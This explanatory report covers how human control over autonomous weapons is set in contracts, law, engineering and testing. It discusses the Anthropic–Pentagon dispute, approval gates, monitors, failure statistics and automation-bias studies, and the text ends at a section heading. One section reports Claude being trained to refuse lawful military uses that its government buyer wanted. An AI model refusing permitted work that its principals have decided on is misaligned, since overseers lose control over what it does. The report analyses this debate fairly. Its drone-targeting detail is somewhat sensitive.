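An export licence is a government's permission to send a particular weapon, or its software and technical data, to a particular buyer. Officials mainly consider the item, its recipient and the buyer's likely use of it. They can refuse to license a drone that searches for its own targets, or allow only a version that requires human approval. The European Union regulation leaves these decisions to national governments, so two member states could export the same EU-funded drone on different terms.

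An export licence is a much weaker control once the buyer has the drone. If the manufacturer later sends an update that adds a search mode, the update may need its own licence, which gives officials another chance to review it. But if the manufacturer shipped the drone with the search mode installed and switched off, an army technician can turn it on in a settings menu without a new licence, because nothing crosses a border.

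An exporting government can enforce a buyer's written promise about how it will use a drone only if it can detect a breach. Inspectors can count the drones in a depot fairly easily, but to learn which mode crews had used, they would need the drones' logs, which few armies would hand over during a war. If inspectors found a breach, the exporting government could withhold spare parts, updates and future sales, which works best when the buyer has no other supplier.

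Manufacturers could remove the search software from the export version, which is more reliable than switching it off. They could instead lock it with a digital key that they keep. Many buyers would object to a foreign company holding the key to their weapons, and the United States now objects to its own suppliers having that kind of power.

### What Anthropic refused

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows how much a supplier can achieve through terms of use. The product was Claude, a general-purpose AI model, not a weapon. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* sets out the undisputed facts. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California issued it on 27 August 2026.

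American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. At first, the Pentagon did not treat these limits as a security problem. It gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance and, in July 2025, awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million.

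That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how serious a mistake could be. Anthropic therefore refused partly because of its judgment about the product, but it also considered the two limits essential to its founding purpose. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

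Anthropic had no technical way to enforce the usage policy. After delivering a model, the company could not change it, shut it down or see what officials typed into it. Monitoring software in the government version gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic couldn't read the scores and the software couldn't block anything. If an officer had used Claude to choose targets for a swarm of drones, the company might have learned about it only from news reports.

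The Pentagon gave a very different account. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, wrote that Anthropic was seeking an "operational veto". He later said that at a meeting in December 2025, the company's leaders expected officials to call them in real time for permission to make an exception to one of the limits. If that is accurate, the offer was unworkable, because a commander facing a missile attack can't wait for a company's permission. But Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond the usage policy itself.

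On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the new terms. He warned that if it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. Lin observed that the first threat treats Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treats it as essential. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth ordered the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with the company.

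### Why two courts disagreed

Anthropic (2026) explains in a court brief that the Pentagon used two different laws to exclude the company, which challenged each designation in a different court.

The law in the California case defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. Lin ruled that the law was aimed at covert acts such as hacking, and that openly insisting on contract terms doesn't make a supplier an adversary. She also found that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She accepted that the Pentagon could choose its own suppliers. The government was expected to appeal, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

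On 25 September the D.C. Circuit appeals court upheld the other designation 2–1. The law behind that designation covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority held that Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it not to perform certain tasks, and that the law applies even without a bad motive, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reported that the judges had "no quarrel" with the California ruling and no reason to doubt Anthropic's intentions. But they found that the Pentagon had acted because of the contract dispute, not the company's speech.

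Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought "manipulate" should mean something subversive or deceptive, like the words around it in the law. Otherwise, she warned, the government could designate any contractor that enforced lawful restrictions it disliked.

The difference between a usage policy in a contract and a trained refusal matters for weapons makers because only the refusal changes the product, and it can stop the product from working as the buyer wants. National Law Review warns that the majority's reasoning could apply to ordinary commercial features, such as the ability to push software updates. By the same logic, a drone maker that built in an approval step might be at risk if the Pentagon wanted it removed. The maker would be much safer if the Pentagon had originally asked for the step.

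The September ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in their work for the department. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling turns a law meant for hostile foreign actors into one that could apply to every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government urged the court on 18 November to refuse.

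### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon on the day Anthropic was excluded and published parts of it the next day. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists among its red lines "No use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems." The contract wording it quotes is much narrower, and bars using the AI system "to independently direct autonomous weapons" only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control".

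Because Directive 3000.09 doesn't require a person to approve each attack, the clause on its own seems to add little to what Pentagon policy already prohibits. The word "independently" narrows the clause further, since an officer who approved a model's whole list of targets at once could say the model hadn't directed anything independently.

Besides this clause, OpenAI relies on running its models only in the cloud, keeping control of their safety software and being able to end the contract if the government breaks the terms. It argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board, and the agreement doesn't provide one. This is a good argument about the last part of an attack, because a drone that has lost its radio link can't use a model in a data centre.

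Much of a targeting decision can happen before the drone leaves the ground. A model in the cloud could compare surveillance images with pictures of rocket launchers, rank the matches and send their coordinates to software that assigns drones. OpenAI's classifiers, which screen for prohibited uses, might identify this as targeting work. They wouldn't necessarily show whether anybody had examined each match, because the approval could happen in another program on a network that OpenAI can't see. If an operator clicked "approve" after two seconds, the record of that click would also be on that network.

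OpenAI also promises to keep its own cleared personnel "in the loop". These are engineers and safety researchers who help the government use the models. Their presence could discourage misuse, but the company doesn't describe any role for them in approving attacks.

The company says later policy changes can't loosen the limits, because the contract refers to laws and policies as they exist today. The published wording only partly supports this. The sentence on testing gives the directive's date, 25 January 2023, but the sentence on autonomous weapons refers to "Department policy" without a date. The difference could matter soon, since Trump has ordered a rewrite of the directive.

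### What NSPM-11 demands of suppliers

In June 2026 the White House made the Pentagon's position general policy. NSPM-11, the memorandum that ordered the rewrite, directs national security agencies to ensure that no company can prevent the use of an AI system that troops depend on. Agencies must also ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially modify such a system without the government's knowledge and approval. They can do this "through contractual clauses or other means".

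The rule has an obvious military purpose, since a manufacturer with a remote off switch could use it in the middle of a battle, or an enemy could steal the means to do so. The rule doesn't weaken an operator's ability to call off an attack, and the Pentagon can still order a drone that waits for approval. But the supplier can no longer enforce such a limit against the government's wishes.

OpenAI's arrangement seems hard to reconcile with the memorandum. The company keeps "full discretion" over its safety software, updates its classifiers and could withdraw a cloud service if it ended the contract. On a plain reading, each of these gives it some ability to prevent or change the government's use of the system. The Pentagon may have approved them by signing the agreement, but the memorandum was issued more than three months later and has no guidance on how to treat existing contracts.

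The memorandum also directs agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that show a repeated "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with its policies. This also applies to the companies' work as subcontractors. Agencies may grant waivers of up to a year if national security requires it, and must report each waiver to two of the president's advisers within 30 days.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* describes this as a requirement to drop AI companies that repeatedly limit government use, and notes that many see it as a response to the Anthropic dispute. That is probably the intention, but the policies also require AI to be reliable, controllable and lawful, so an agency could in principle use the same provision against a supplier whose targeting software operators couldn't control. Outsiders can't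 force an agency to do so, because the memorandum creates no rights enforceable in court. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the American privacy group EPIC, dismisses the memorandum's assurances about constitutional rights as "lip service".

### Whether companies or governments should set the limits

One argument for state control is Luckey's point that elected governments should set the limits. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from the Trump-aligned America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argues that the California ruling gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when an important supplier keeps control over lawful military uses of its technology. Soldiers need to know before a battle what their software will do. Government rules can also cover every supplier, not just one company's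 products.

Companies also have a good argument, because they often know best how their products fail. Few people would object if a missile maker refused to certify a missile beyond its tested range, and Amodei's point about Claude's reliability was similar. A promise to follow the law may also add little when the law sets no minimum for what an operator must see or do. Leon Panetta, a former CIA director, and other former security officials have backed Anthropic in court, arguing that its position strengthens the American lead in AI (Foretek, 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*).

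The two sides agree on more than their language suggests. Thayer accepts that a company may decline the government's business, and Amodei accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. They disagree over what the government may do to a company that declines. Losing the contract is an ordinary business risk, but a ban that reaches the company's other customers is a much heavier penalty and could discourage suppliers from admitting that a product isn't ready.

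Company limits are a weak way to keep people in control of targeting, even when the courts protect those limits. When Anthropic refused, the Pentagon lost one supplier and had an agreement with another the same day. A limit meant to apply to every weapon has to come from the state, but suppliers should be free to explain what their products can't do safely and to refuse uses they consider unsafe.

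### What a testable requirement would contain

Neither the European regulation nor OpenAI's published clause contains a requirement for operator approval that an inspector could test. Inspectors could disagree about whether a drone allows "meaningful human control". The most testable part of OpenAI's clause calls for AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems to be tested in realistic environments. Those tests are meant to show that the system performs "as intended", so a drone intended to attack without approval could pass.

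A contract for the loitering munition could be far more specific. It might forbid the drone to begin its final dive unless an operator has confirmed that particular vehicle on live video within the previous 60 seconds. It would also have to state what the drone does if the link fails before or after that confirmation, who can change the setting, and what record the drone keeps. A tester could then jam the link on a range, put a similar lorry beside the launcher and observe what the drone does.

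Any fixed number will be wrong for some weapons, which is a reasonable argument for flexible wording in national policy. That argument is less convincing for an individual contract, because by then the army knows which weapon it is buying and roughly where it expects to use it. If an enemy could exploit the exact number, the army could keep that part of the contract secret and still test the weapon against it.

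## How limits are built in, tested and audited

If a contract requires an operator to confirm each target, the drone needs a mechanism that blocks the attack until the operator does so. Engineers can build such mechanisms fairly cheaply, and testers can check most of them on a test range. They are reliable when a clock or sensor can measure the limit, such as distance, elapsed time or the presence of a radio signal. They help much less with deciding whether a vehicle is a lawful target.

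### Approval gates, aborts and lost links

An approval gate is a point in the attack that the weapon can't pass without a person's command. In the loitering munition that hunts a rocket launcher near a village, the software might send the operator a picture, a position and a track number, which labels the object the munition is following. If the operator confirms, the control station sends back a coded message with the track number and the time. A circuit between the flight computer and the warhead checks the message and doesn't arm the warhead if the code is wrong or the approval is too old.

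An approval gate stops the software from attacking something nobody has approved, but it can't detect whether the operator studied the picture or just tapped the screen. The approval also applies to a track number, which may stay the same if the tracker slips from a missile launcher to a lorry parked next to it. An expiry time reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. If approvals last 60 seconds and the weapon's dive takes ten, the operator's information could be 70 seconds old at impact, and a car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers almost a kilometre in that time.

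Engineers can build the gate as a software setting or as a separate circuit. A technician can switch off the setting from a menu, but bypassing the circuit takes tools and leaves traces. Testers can also examine a small circuit thoroughly, which they can't do with the recognition software.

An abort function lets a person stop an attack after approving it, for example because a family car has pulled up beside the launcher. Delays limit how late it can work. If the video arrives half a second late, the operator takes a second and a half to react, the command takes another half second to reach the drone, and the drone needs one second to pull away, the total delay is three and a half seconds. At 30 metres a second, the drone covers 105 metres in that time, so the operator cannot stop the attack once the drone is closer than that to its target. A company that advertises an abort function should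 be able to state this distance for its product and say where the drone goes after an abort, since an armed drone that breaks off over a road may come down in a nearby village.

Engineers can design a drone to attack unless it receives a signal to stop, or to attack only while it keeps receiving a signal to continue. An operator with a good link would hardly notice the difference, but under jamming the first drone completes its attack and the second breaks off. The second design gives the operator firmer control, but an enemy can defeat it by mounting a jammer on the targeted launcher, which is the problem terminal guidance is meant to solve.

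A drone's response to a lost link should depend on how far the attack has gone. Before the operator approves the attack, the drone could circle for a minute in case the link returns, then fly to a safe place to land. After approval, it could continue towards the confirmed target for a fixed number of seconds. If it instead starts searching for its own target, it has become an autonomous weapon. Testers should jam the link at each of these stages. They should also test a partial failure, which can be more dangerous than a complete one. If commands still get through but the video has frozen, an operator may approve an attack based on an old picture, unless the control station checks the time on each frame.

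### Limits on area, time and type of target

A drone can enforce a limit on area by comparing its position with a boundary stored in memory, and a limit on time by checking its clock. These limits keep a faulty or disconnected drone from attacking something far away or acting on outdated intelligence. They don't protect people inside the boundary, and if an officer draws it around a village as well as a road, the drone will enforce it just as reliably.

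The area limit also depends on accurate navigation. Jammers can block satellite signals, and false signals can make a drone's computer calculate the wrong position. A drone may then have to estimate its position from its speed and heading, and the error grows as it flies. If the error is 2 percent of the distance flown, the drone could be 400 metres off after 20 kilometres, which is enough for it to treat a small village outside the boundary as inside. Engineers can leave a margin inside the boundary and make the drone break off when its possible error exceeds that margin.

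A list of permitted target classes restricts which matches can lead to an attack, so a drone sent after rocket launchers should not attack a tank or an ambulance that its software has correctly recognised. The list is less useful for kinds of objects that were missing from the training data. Many image classifiers divide their score among the classes they were trained on, so a fire engine with a ladder on its roof can get a high score as a launcher if the training data had no fire engines. Engineers can add a class for unknown objects, but people outside the company should choose the objects for testing it, because developers tend to pick things they have already thought of.

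An object's class also doesn't determine its legal status. A launcher whose crew is surrendering has the same outline and heat pattern as one that is about to fire, and so does a launcher that friendly troops captured an hour ago.

### Confidence thresholds and false alarms

Recognition software usually gives each match a score, and the drone reports or attacks only objects that score above a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but makes the software miss more real targets. Choosing a threshold is hard because the share of alerts that are correct depends heavily on how many military vehicles are around.

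Suppose a detector flags 95 percent of military vehicles and 2 percent of civilian ones, and that 1 in 100 vehicles on a village road is military. Of 10,000 passing vehicles, 100 are military, and the detector flags 95 of them. It also flags 198 of the 9,900 civilian vehicles. About two-thirds of the 293 alerts are therefore for civilian vehicles, even though the detector classifies about 98 percent of all vehicles correctly.

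The same detector does very well near a front line where half the traffic is military.

| Military share of traffic | Correct alerts per 10,000 vehicles | False alerts per 10,000 vehicles | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 4,750 | 100 | 98% |
| 1 in 10 | 950 | 180 | 84% |
| 1 in 100 | 95 | 198 | 32% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9 or 10 | 200 | about 5% |

The score an operator sees on the screen can mislead for the same reason. Suppose engineers check their software on a set of pictures in which half the vehicles are military, and find that matches with a score of 95 percent are right 95 percent of the time. On a road where 1 vehicle in 100 is military, matches with that score would be right only about 16 percent of the time, even if the software recognised vehicles just as well, because there are far more civilian vehicles to mistake for military ones.

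For 95 percent of alerts on the village road to be correct while the detector still catches 95 percent of military vehicles, it could wrongly flag only about one civilian vehicle in 2,000. Adding a second sensor might bring false alerts down to that rate. If a heat sensor had the same error rates as the camera, and the drone counted only matches on which both agreed, it would catch about 90 percent of military vehicles, and about 96 percent of its alerts would be correct. These figures hold only if the two sensors' errors are unrelated. Both could misclassify a civilian lorry with a hot diesel engine and a stack of pipes as a military vehicle.

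Shorter searches reduce the number of false alerts, but not the proportion of alerts that are wrong. If 200 civilian vehicles cross the area in half an hour, the camera alone produces about four false alerts in that time, and one or two in a ten-minute search. For a drone that attacks the first match without approval, the danger in any one attack therefore depends mostly on where it searches and how good its detector is.

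### Runtime assurance

Autonomy software is too complicated to test in every situation, and when parts of it come from machine learning, nobody can read the code and predict each output. Runtime assurance adds a much simpler program, called a monitor, that checks a few measurements many times a second while the complex software flies the aircraft. If a measurement reaches a set limit, the monitor switches control to a basic backup routine or to a person. In his second article for the Lieber Institute, Gerald Mako writes that American developers have been building in monitors that follow the industry standard ASTM F3269-21.

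The monitor has to check whether the backup routine can still keep the drone inside its permitted area, and trigger the routine before it is too late. A drone that flies at 30 metres a second and banks at 30 degrees turns in a circle with a radius of about 160 metres, so if it is heading straight for the edge, it has to start turning at least 160 metres away. A one-second delay adds another 30 metres, and engineers should also allow for wind and the likely navigation error. They can calculate the required distance in advance for every speed and heading. If their assumptions are correct, the drone will stay inside the area however badly the complex software malfunctions.

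A monitor can enforce several of a weapon's limits because checking each one takes only a simple comparison. It can block an attack outside the permitted area, after the deadline or without a valid approval.

A monitor can't check proportionality by comparing sensor readings, because no sensor on a drone measures expected civilian harm or military advantage. The drone's camera may show people in the street but not the family asleep in the house behind them. The military advantage depends on the commander's plans and on what the target is doing. Destroying a launcher that is about to fire on a crowded town gives a far greater advantage than destroying one that has broken down, so no single limit on civilian harm would be right for both.

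Engineers could build a rough substitute, such as a rule that blocks any attack when the software counts more than two people within 50 metres of the target. That would prevent some terrible mistakes, and a commander could lower the limit to zero near a village. But the count would come from the same sort of recognition software whose errors the monitor is meant to catch. The rule would also treat soldiers and children alike, and an attack that stayed under the limit could still be unlawful if it achieved very little. A cap on expected casualties is worth having as a backstop, but a person still has to judge the attack first.

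Some situations also have no safe fallback. An aircraft that breaks off an attack can usually climb and circle, but a ship's gun that stops firing at an incoming missile leaves the crew exposed to it.

### The flight that switched software in mid-air

An autonomous aircraft can pass a flight test that doesn't test targeting, as one did over the Mojave Desert on 24 February 2026. Anduril's uncrewed jet, the YFQ-44A or Fury, took off and flew itself to a set point, where Shield AI's Hivemind software took over and carried out a series of test tasks. Anduril then switched the aircraft to its own Lattice software, which completed the same tasks before the jet landed.

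The switch was possible because the US Air Force separates flight software, which keeps the aircraft stable and safe, from mission software, which carries out the orders. An Air Force officer called the mission software "essentially the pilot in the seat" at a conference panel covered by Air & Space Forces Magazine. A government-owned standard defines how the two connect, so any approved mission software can run on any compatible aircraft. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem* presents the standard as part of a new way of buying weapons that puts speed and software first.

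The flight showed that two companies' programs could run on the same aircraft, and that control could pass from one to the other in flight. Shield AI's *Hivemind successfully completes first CCA flight test aboard Anduril’s YFQ-44A aircraft* (2026) also reports that Hivemind completed every test point needed to demonstrate full integration. Because both programs flew the same tasks on the same aircraft, the Air Force could compare them fairly directly, and it gained some protection against depending on a single supplier.

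The Aviationist describes the tasks as representative of combat, but the account in Air & Space Forces Magazine doesn't mention target selection, weapons, jamming or an operator approving an attack. The flight is therefore good evidence about how programs connect but very weak evidence about human control. A test of human control might have put a civilian aircraft near the target, or cut the link just after the operator gave an order. In April, Northrop Grumman's Talon IQ test aircraft switched between three companies' programs during a three-hour flight. Mako values such flights for their records, which lawyers can use to check whether software behaves consistently, but records of manoeuvres contain little information about how the software tells targets apart.

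Later tests of Fury were more relevant to human control. Before Fury's first live missile shot in July, the U.S. Air Force flew the jet with inert weapons and then checked in simulation that it carried out operators' commands precisely. Testing an approval gate also requires showing that the aircraft doesn't fire when a command is missing, garbled or out of date, and testers have to look for those failures deliberately.

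Air Force officials like the separation of software because they can update the mission software often without endangering the basic safety of the aircraft. "You're going to keep getting better and better," Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who oversees the purchase of fighters, said of the programme. But the separation doesn't prevent an update from changing which objects the software flags as targets.

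### What a clean test record proves

If testers fly a loitering munition against 300 targets and it never dives without approval, they can at most put an upper limit on how often it would do so. They can't conclude that it never will.

If the drone has a probability *p* of failing in each independent trial, its chance of getting through *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5 percent. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3.0. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the upper bound is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

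If a drone completes 300 trials without a failure, the testers can claim with 95 percent confidence only that its failure rate is under 1 percent. A drone that fails on average once in 100 attacks would have about a 5 percent chance of passing all 300 trials, and one that fails once in 200 would have about a 22 percent chance. To support a claim of less than one failure in 1,000, the testers would need about 3,000 trials without a failure. A single failure in the original 300 would raise the upper bound on the failure rate to about 1.6 percent.

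Whether a 1 percent failure rate is acceptable depends partly on the size of the attack. If an army launched 96 drones at once, the maximum for China's Atlas swarm, and each had an independent 1 percent chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure would be about 62 percent.

The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble real use and don't all test the same thing. Three hundred flights down one desert road in bright sunlight mostly repeat one trial. Software tends to fail the same way under the same conditions, so if it mistakes a snow-covered lorry for a launcher once, it will probably do so all winter, and no number of summer flights would reveal the problem. A good test plan therefore varies the light, weather, background, vehicles and jamming, and assigns someone to try to make the drone fail.

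Simulation can supply thousands of trials at little cost, which matters for a weapon that destroys itself each time it is used. It is very good for finding failures but less convincing as evidence of a low failure rate, because the simulator contains only the lorries and weather that its programmers put in. The best compromise is probably to look for weaknesses in simulation, then repeat the worst cases in real flights and check that the results agree.

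Proving that a detector makes few mistakes takes a similar effort. To support the rate of one false alert per 2,000 civilian vehicles, testers would have to show the software about 6,000 different civilian vehicles and get no false alerts. This is feasible with recorded video, but the vehicles would have to be the kinds people drive where the army expects to fight.

The Pentagon has been slow to add some helpful methods to its testing policies. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the American government for Congress, compared those policies with the practices of companies that develop complex products quickly. Those companies involve testers early, test in repeated rounds, collect users' opinions throughout and use digital twins, which are detailed software models of a product. According to MeriTalk's *GAO Flags Gaps in DOD Testing Policies*, the GAO found little of this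 in the policies for the two purchasing routes that account for most spending on weapons, but more in the policies for software and urgent purchases. That is mildly encouraging for commercial drones, which the armed services often buy through faster routes.

### Weapons reviews and software that changes

In a weapons review under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a state determines whether using a new weapon would be illegal "in some or all circumstances". The United States is not a party to the protocol but conducts similar reviews under its own policy. These are separate from the Pentagon's senior review of autonomous weapons.

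Reviewers generally start with what the weapon does and how the army means to use it. They check whether it falls under a treaty ban or restriction, such as the ban on blinding lasers. They then consider whether it would cause unnecessary suffering and whether it is indiscriminate by nature. A weapon is indiscriminate by nature if its users can't direct it at a particular military target or can't limit its effects as the law requires. Reviewers can approve the weapon, reject it or approve it with conditions. For the loitering munition, a condition might forbid crews from using the search mode within two kilometres of a built-up area.

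Reviewers of an ordinary shell rely mostly on measurements of accuracy and blast, which stay valid for years because the shell doesn't change. Mako points out that traditional reviews treated software the same way, since its behaviour stayed fixed once the weapon entered service. For the searching drone, reviewers need to know how often the detector raises false alarms where the army will use it, how far navigation errors can move the boundary, and what happens when the link fails. They also have to judge whether an ordinary crew can understand what is on the screen.

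Suppliers may not provide all the evidence, since many keep their algorithms secret. The Air Force complained in a GAO survey that industry partners' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog post on the results. Testers can still run secret software and count its errors, but it is much harder to predict where else it will fail if they don't know which pictures the company trained it on.

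Updates cause a deeper problem, because they may replace the software a review approved before a crew launches the drone. An update might raise the share of military vehicles the detector catches from 95 to 97 percent but also raise its false alarm rate from 2 to 4 percent. The company could truthfully advertise better detection, but on the village road only about 20 percent of alerts would be right, down from 32 percent. Strictly speaking, the 300 clean trials would also be evidence only about the old version.

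The weapon's performance can change even if nobody changes the code. A technician can lower the confidence threshold or load a new target profile, and an enemy can start mounting launchers on civilian lorries. A useful approval would therefore cover the complete configuration, including the software version, the threshold, the target profiles and the conditions of use. Inspectors could check that a drone in a depot runs the approved version by calculating a digital fingerprint of its software, which changes if anyone alters even one character.

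A full legal review of every update would be too slow for a war in which both sides keep changing how they jam each other. An army could instead sort updates by what they change. A new battery display might need only a quick check, while a change to recognition, tracking or lost-link behaviour would need another legal review. Between reviews, testers could run each new version on the same library of recorded scenes and compare the errors. They would have to keep adding scenes that the developers hadn't seen, because developers can tune software to pass a familiar test. Sorting is harder when one machine-learning model does several jobs, because retraining it for one can affect the others.

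There is good reason to keep the approval gate and the monitor separate from everything else. If they run on their own hardware and an update can't alter them, reviewers can keep relying on them while the recognition software changes every month. Reviewers would still need new evidence about the targets the software proposes.

### Records that an auditor can trust

After an attack, an investigator needs to know what the operator saw, when they approved the target, which software version was running and whether anyone tried to abort. The drone or its control station can log all of this automatically. To reveal tampering, the software adds to each entry a digital fingerprint calculated from the previous entry. If someone changes an approval time, the fingerprints after it no longer match. The control station should regularly send the latest fingerprint to a separate office, because otherwise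 someone who controlled the whole log could hide a change by recalculating the fingerprints.

Such a log can reveal a crew that approves targets every two seconds, or a unit that has switched off its approval gate. It can't show what an operator was thinking, and it will record the wrong position if the navigation system was wrong. A loitering munition also destroys its onboard records when it explodes. It can transmit them during the flight, but jamming may block those from the last and most important seconds. Auditors should therefore count missing records as well as altered ones, and be suspicious if a unit's logs tend to disappear after its worst strikes.

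### The GAO's audit of ten projects

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, a report to Congress dated 14 October 2026, is a rare audit of whether Pentagon projects follow the department's own guidance on "responsible AI", its approach to making AI safe and trustworthy. A 2021 memo set out six tenets for this approach, and a 2022 plan divided the work into 64 tasks. Alissa Czyz, who directed the audit, told the public broadcaster NPR that the memo's tenets don't have the status of a department instruction, though the Pentagon has signalled that its staff should follow them.

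The GAO surveyed ten parts of the military, including the main services, Special Operations Command and Cyber Command, and asked each about one AI project. Four of the ten officials said that their project's requirements weren't aligned with the responsible-AI tenets. Seven said that someone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, and three didn't know. Six offices had identified risks in using their systems in operations, and four had not. Those four may be the most worrying result, because almost any system has some risk in combat, and the offices may not have looked for it carefully.

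The answers about requirements matter because testers check a product against its requirements. A drone without a stop button can pass if nobody has written down that an operator must be able to stop it. But the answers don't establish that four projects broke a rule or built something dangerous. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports the finding as "no requirements" that matched the tenets, which could mean that a project at an early stage had not written any yet. Czyz confirmed that some of the ten were at an early stage.

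Ten projects are also far too few to describe the whole department, as the GAO cautions. Pentagon officials counted 378 AI projects in February 2026 and thought the real number was probably higher. The GAO didn't pick the ten at random, and even if it had, four out of ten would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 12 to 74 percent. The results also rely on what officials said about their own work between June and August 2025, more than a year before the GAO published its report.

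Several of the projects weren't weapons. *Пентагон намерен внедрить ИИ в бронетехнику и морские беспилотники*, an article in the Russian newspaper Argumenty i Fakty, lists sensors that spot enemy drones from a combat vehicle and target recognition for uncrewed boats, but also software for cyber operations and for watching objects in orbit. The survey is therefore better evidence of how the Pentagon manages AI in general than of how much control people have over targeting.

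The staffing figures are more reliable because they describe one office rather than a sample. The Pentagon's Responsible AI Division had permission to fill ten posts, including one for an AI ethicist, and had filled three by February 2026. Officials said they were unlikely to fill the rest while the office was being reorganised. The individual services do most of the work of checking the 378 projects, but the division's staff supply much of the shared guidance and expertise. Officials told the GAO that more access to such expertise would help them.

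By April 2026, 29 of the plan's 64 tasks remained incomplete, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). The council that coordinates the work didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and officials from four parts of the military said they ran into problems in that period that more collaboration could have helped with. The survey took place almost entirely during that gap, so its results may be worse than they would be now that the council is meeting again.

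The Pentagon's priorities have moved towards speed since the survey. Its January 2026 AI strategy redefined responsible AI to include using models free of supplier restrictions that might limit lawful military uses. In a speech that month, Hegseth said that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". But the Pentagon accepted both of the GAO's recommendations, to give the council a charter and to deal with the staff shortage. A GAO representative confirmed to NPR that it had done neither by 22 October.

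## Experiments on people who supervise automated targeting

Requiring an operator's approval protects nobody if the operator approves everything. Several research teams have tested whether people overrule a machine when it is wrong, with widely varying results. In one study, civilians abandoned most of their judgments when a robot disagreed with them. In another, soldiers trusted software less than other people.

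The experiments test for two opposite errors: automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's advice too much, and algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject it even when there is good reason to trust it. Both can be deadly. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the USS Vincennes, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting correct information from their own combat system.

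### Telling friendly aircraft from enemy ones

The largest of these experiments, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Horowitz and Kahn wanted to go beyond earlier research, such as Cummings's in 2004, which had often been limited to pilots or small samples. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. In most rounds, a supposed teammate then gave an answer, and participants could change theirs. The experimenters varied whether the teammate was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had been extensively tested, and whether its answer was right.

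Participants changed 23 percent of their answers after getting advice. Their response to the AI depended on how much they already knew about the technology. People with the least knowledge and experience changed about 20 percent of their answers, those with a little more changed 25 percent, and those with the most changed 16 percent. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

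Changing an answer wasn't necessarily a mistake, because the advice was often right. Participants had also identified only about 53 percent of the practice aircraft correctly, hardly better than guessing, so many had little reason to prefer their own answer. The experiment is therefore better evidence about which people follow an AI's advice than about which people miss its errors.

Kahn and colleagues measured errors more directly. In May 2025 they gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier experiment who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They focused on the easier pictures, which showed enough of the aircraft to work out the right answer. When the AI was wrong, cadets switched to its answer about 8 percent of the time and the civilians about 18 percent. The figures are adjusted for age, sex, practice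 scores, and knowledge of and trust in AI.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials, which probably overstates their distrust. The paper describes counting only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant, but the figure for cadets seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with their first answer. Cadets who kept their answer in those trials were not rejecting advice. They completed 1,180 of the easier trials and should have received AI advice in four-ninths of them, or about 524, which is close to the 516 trials on which the figure is based.

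### Simulated drone strikes

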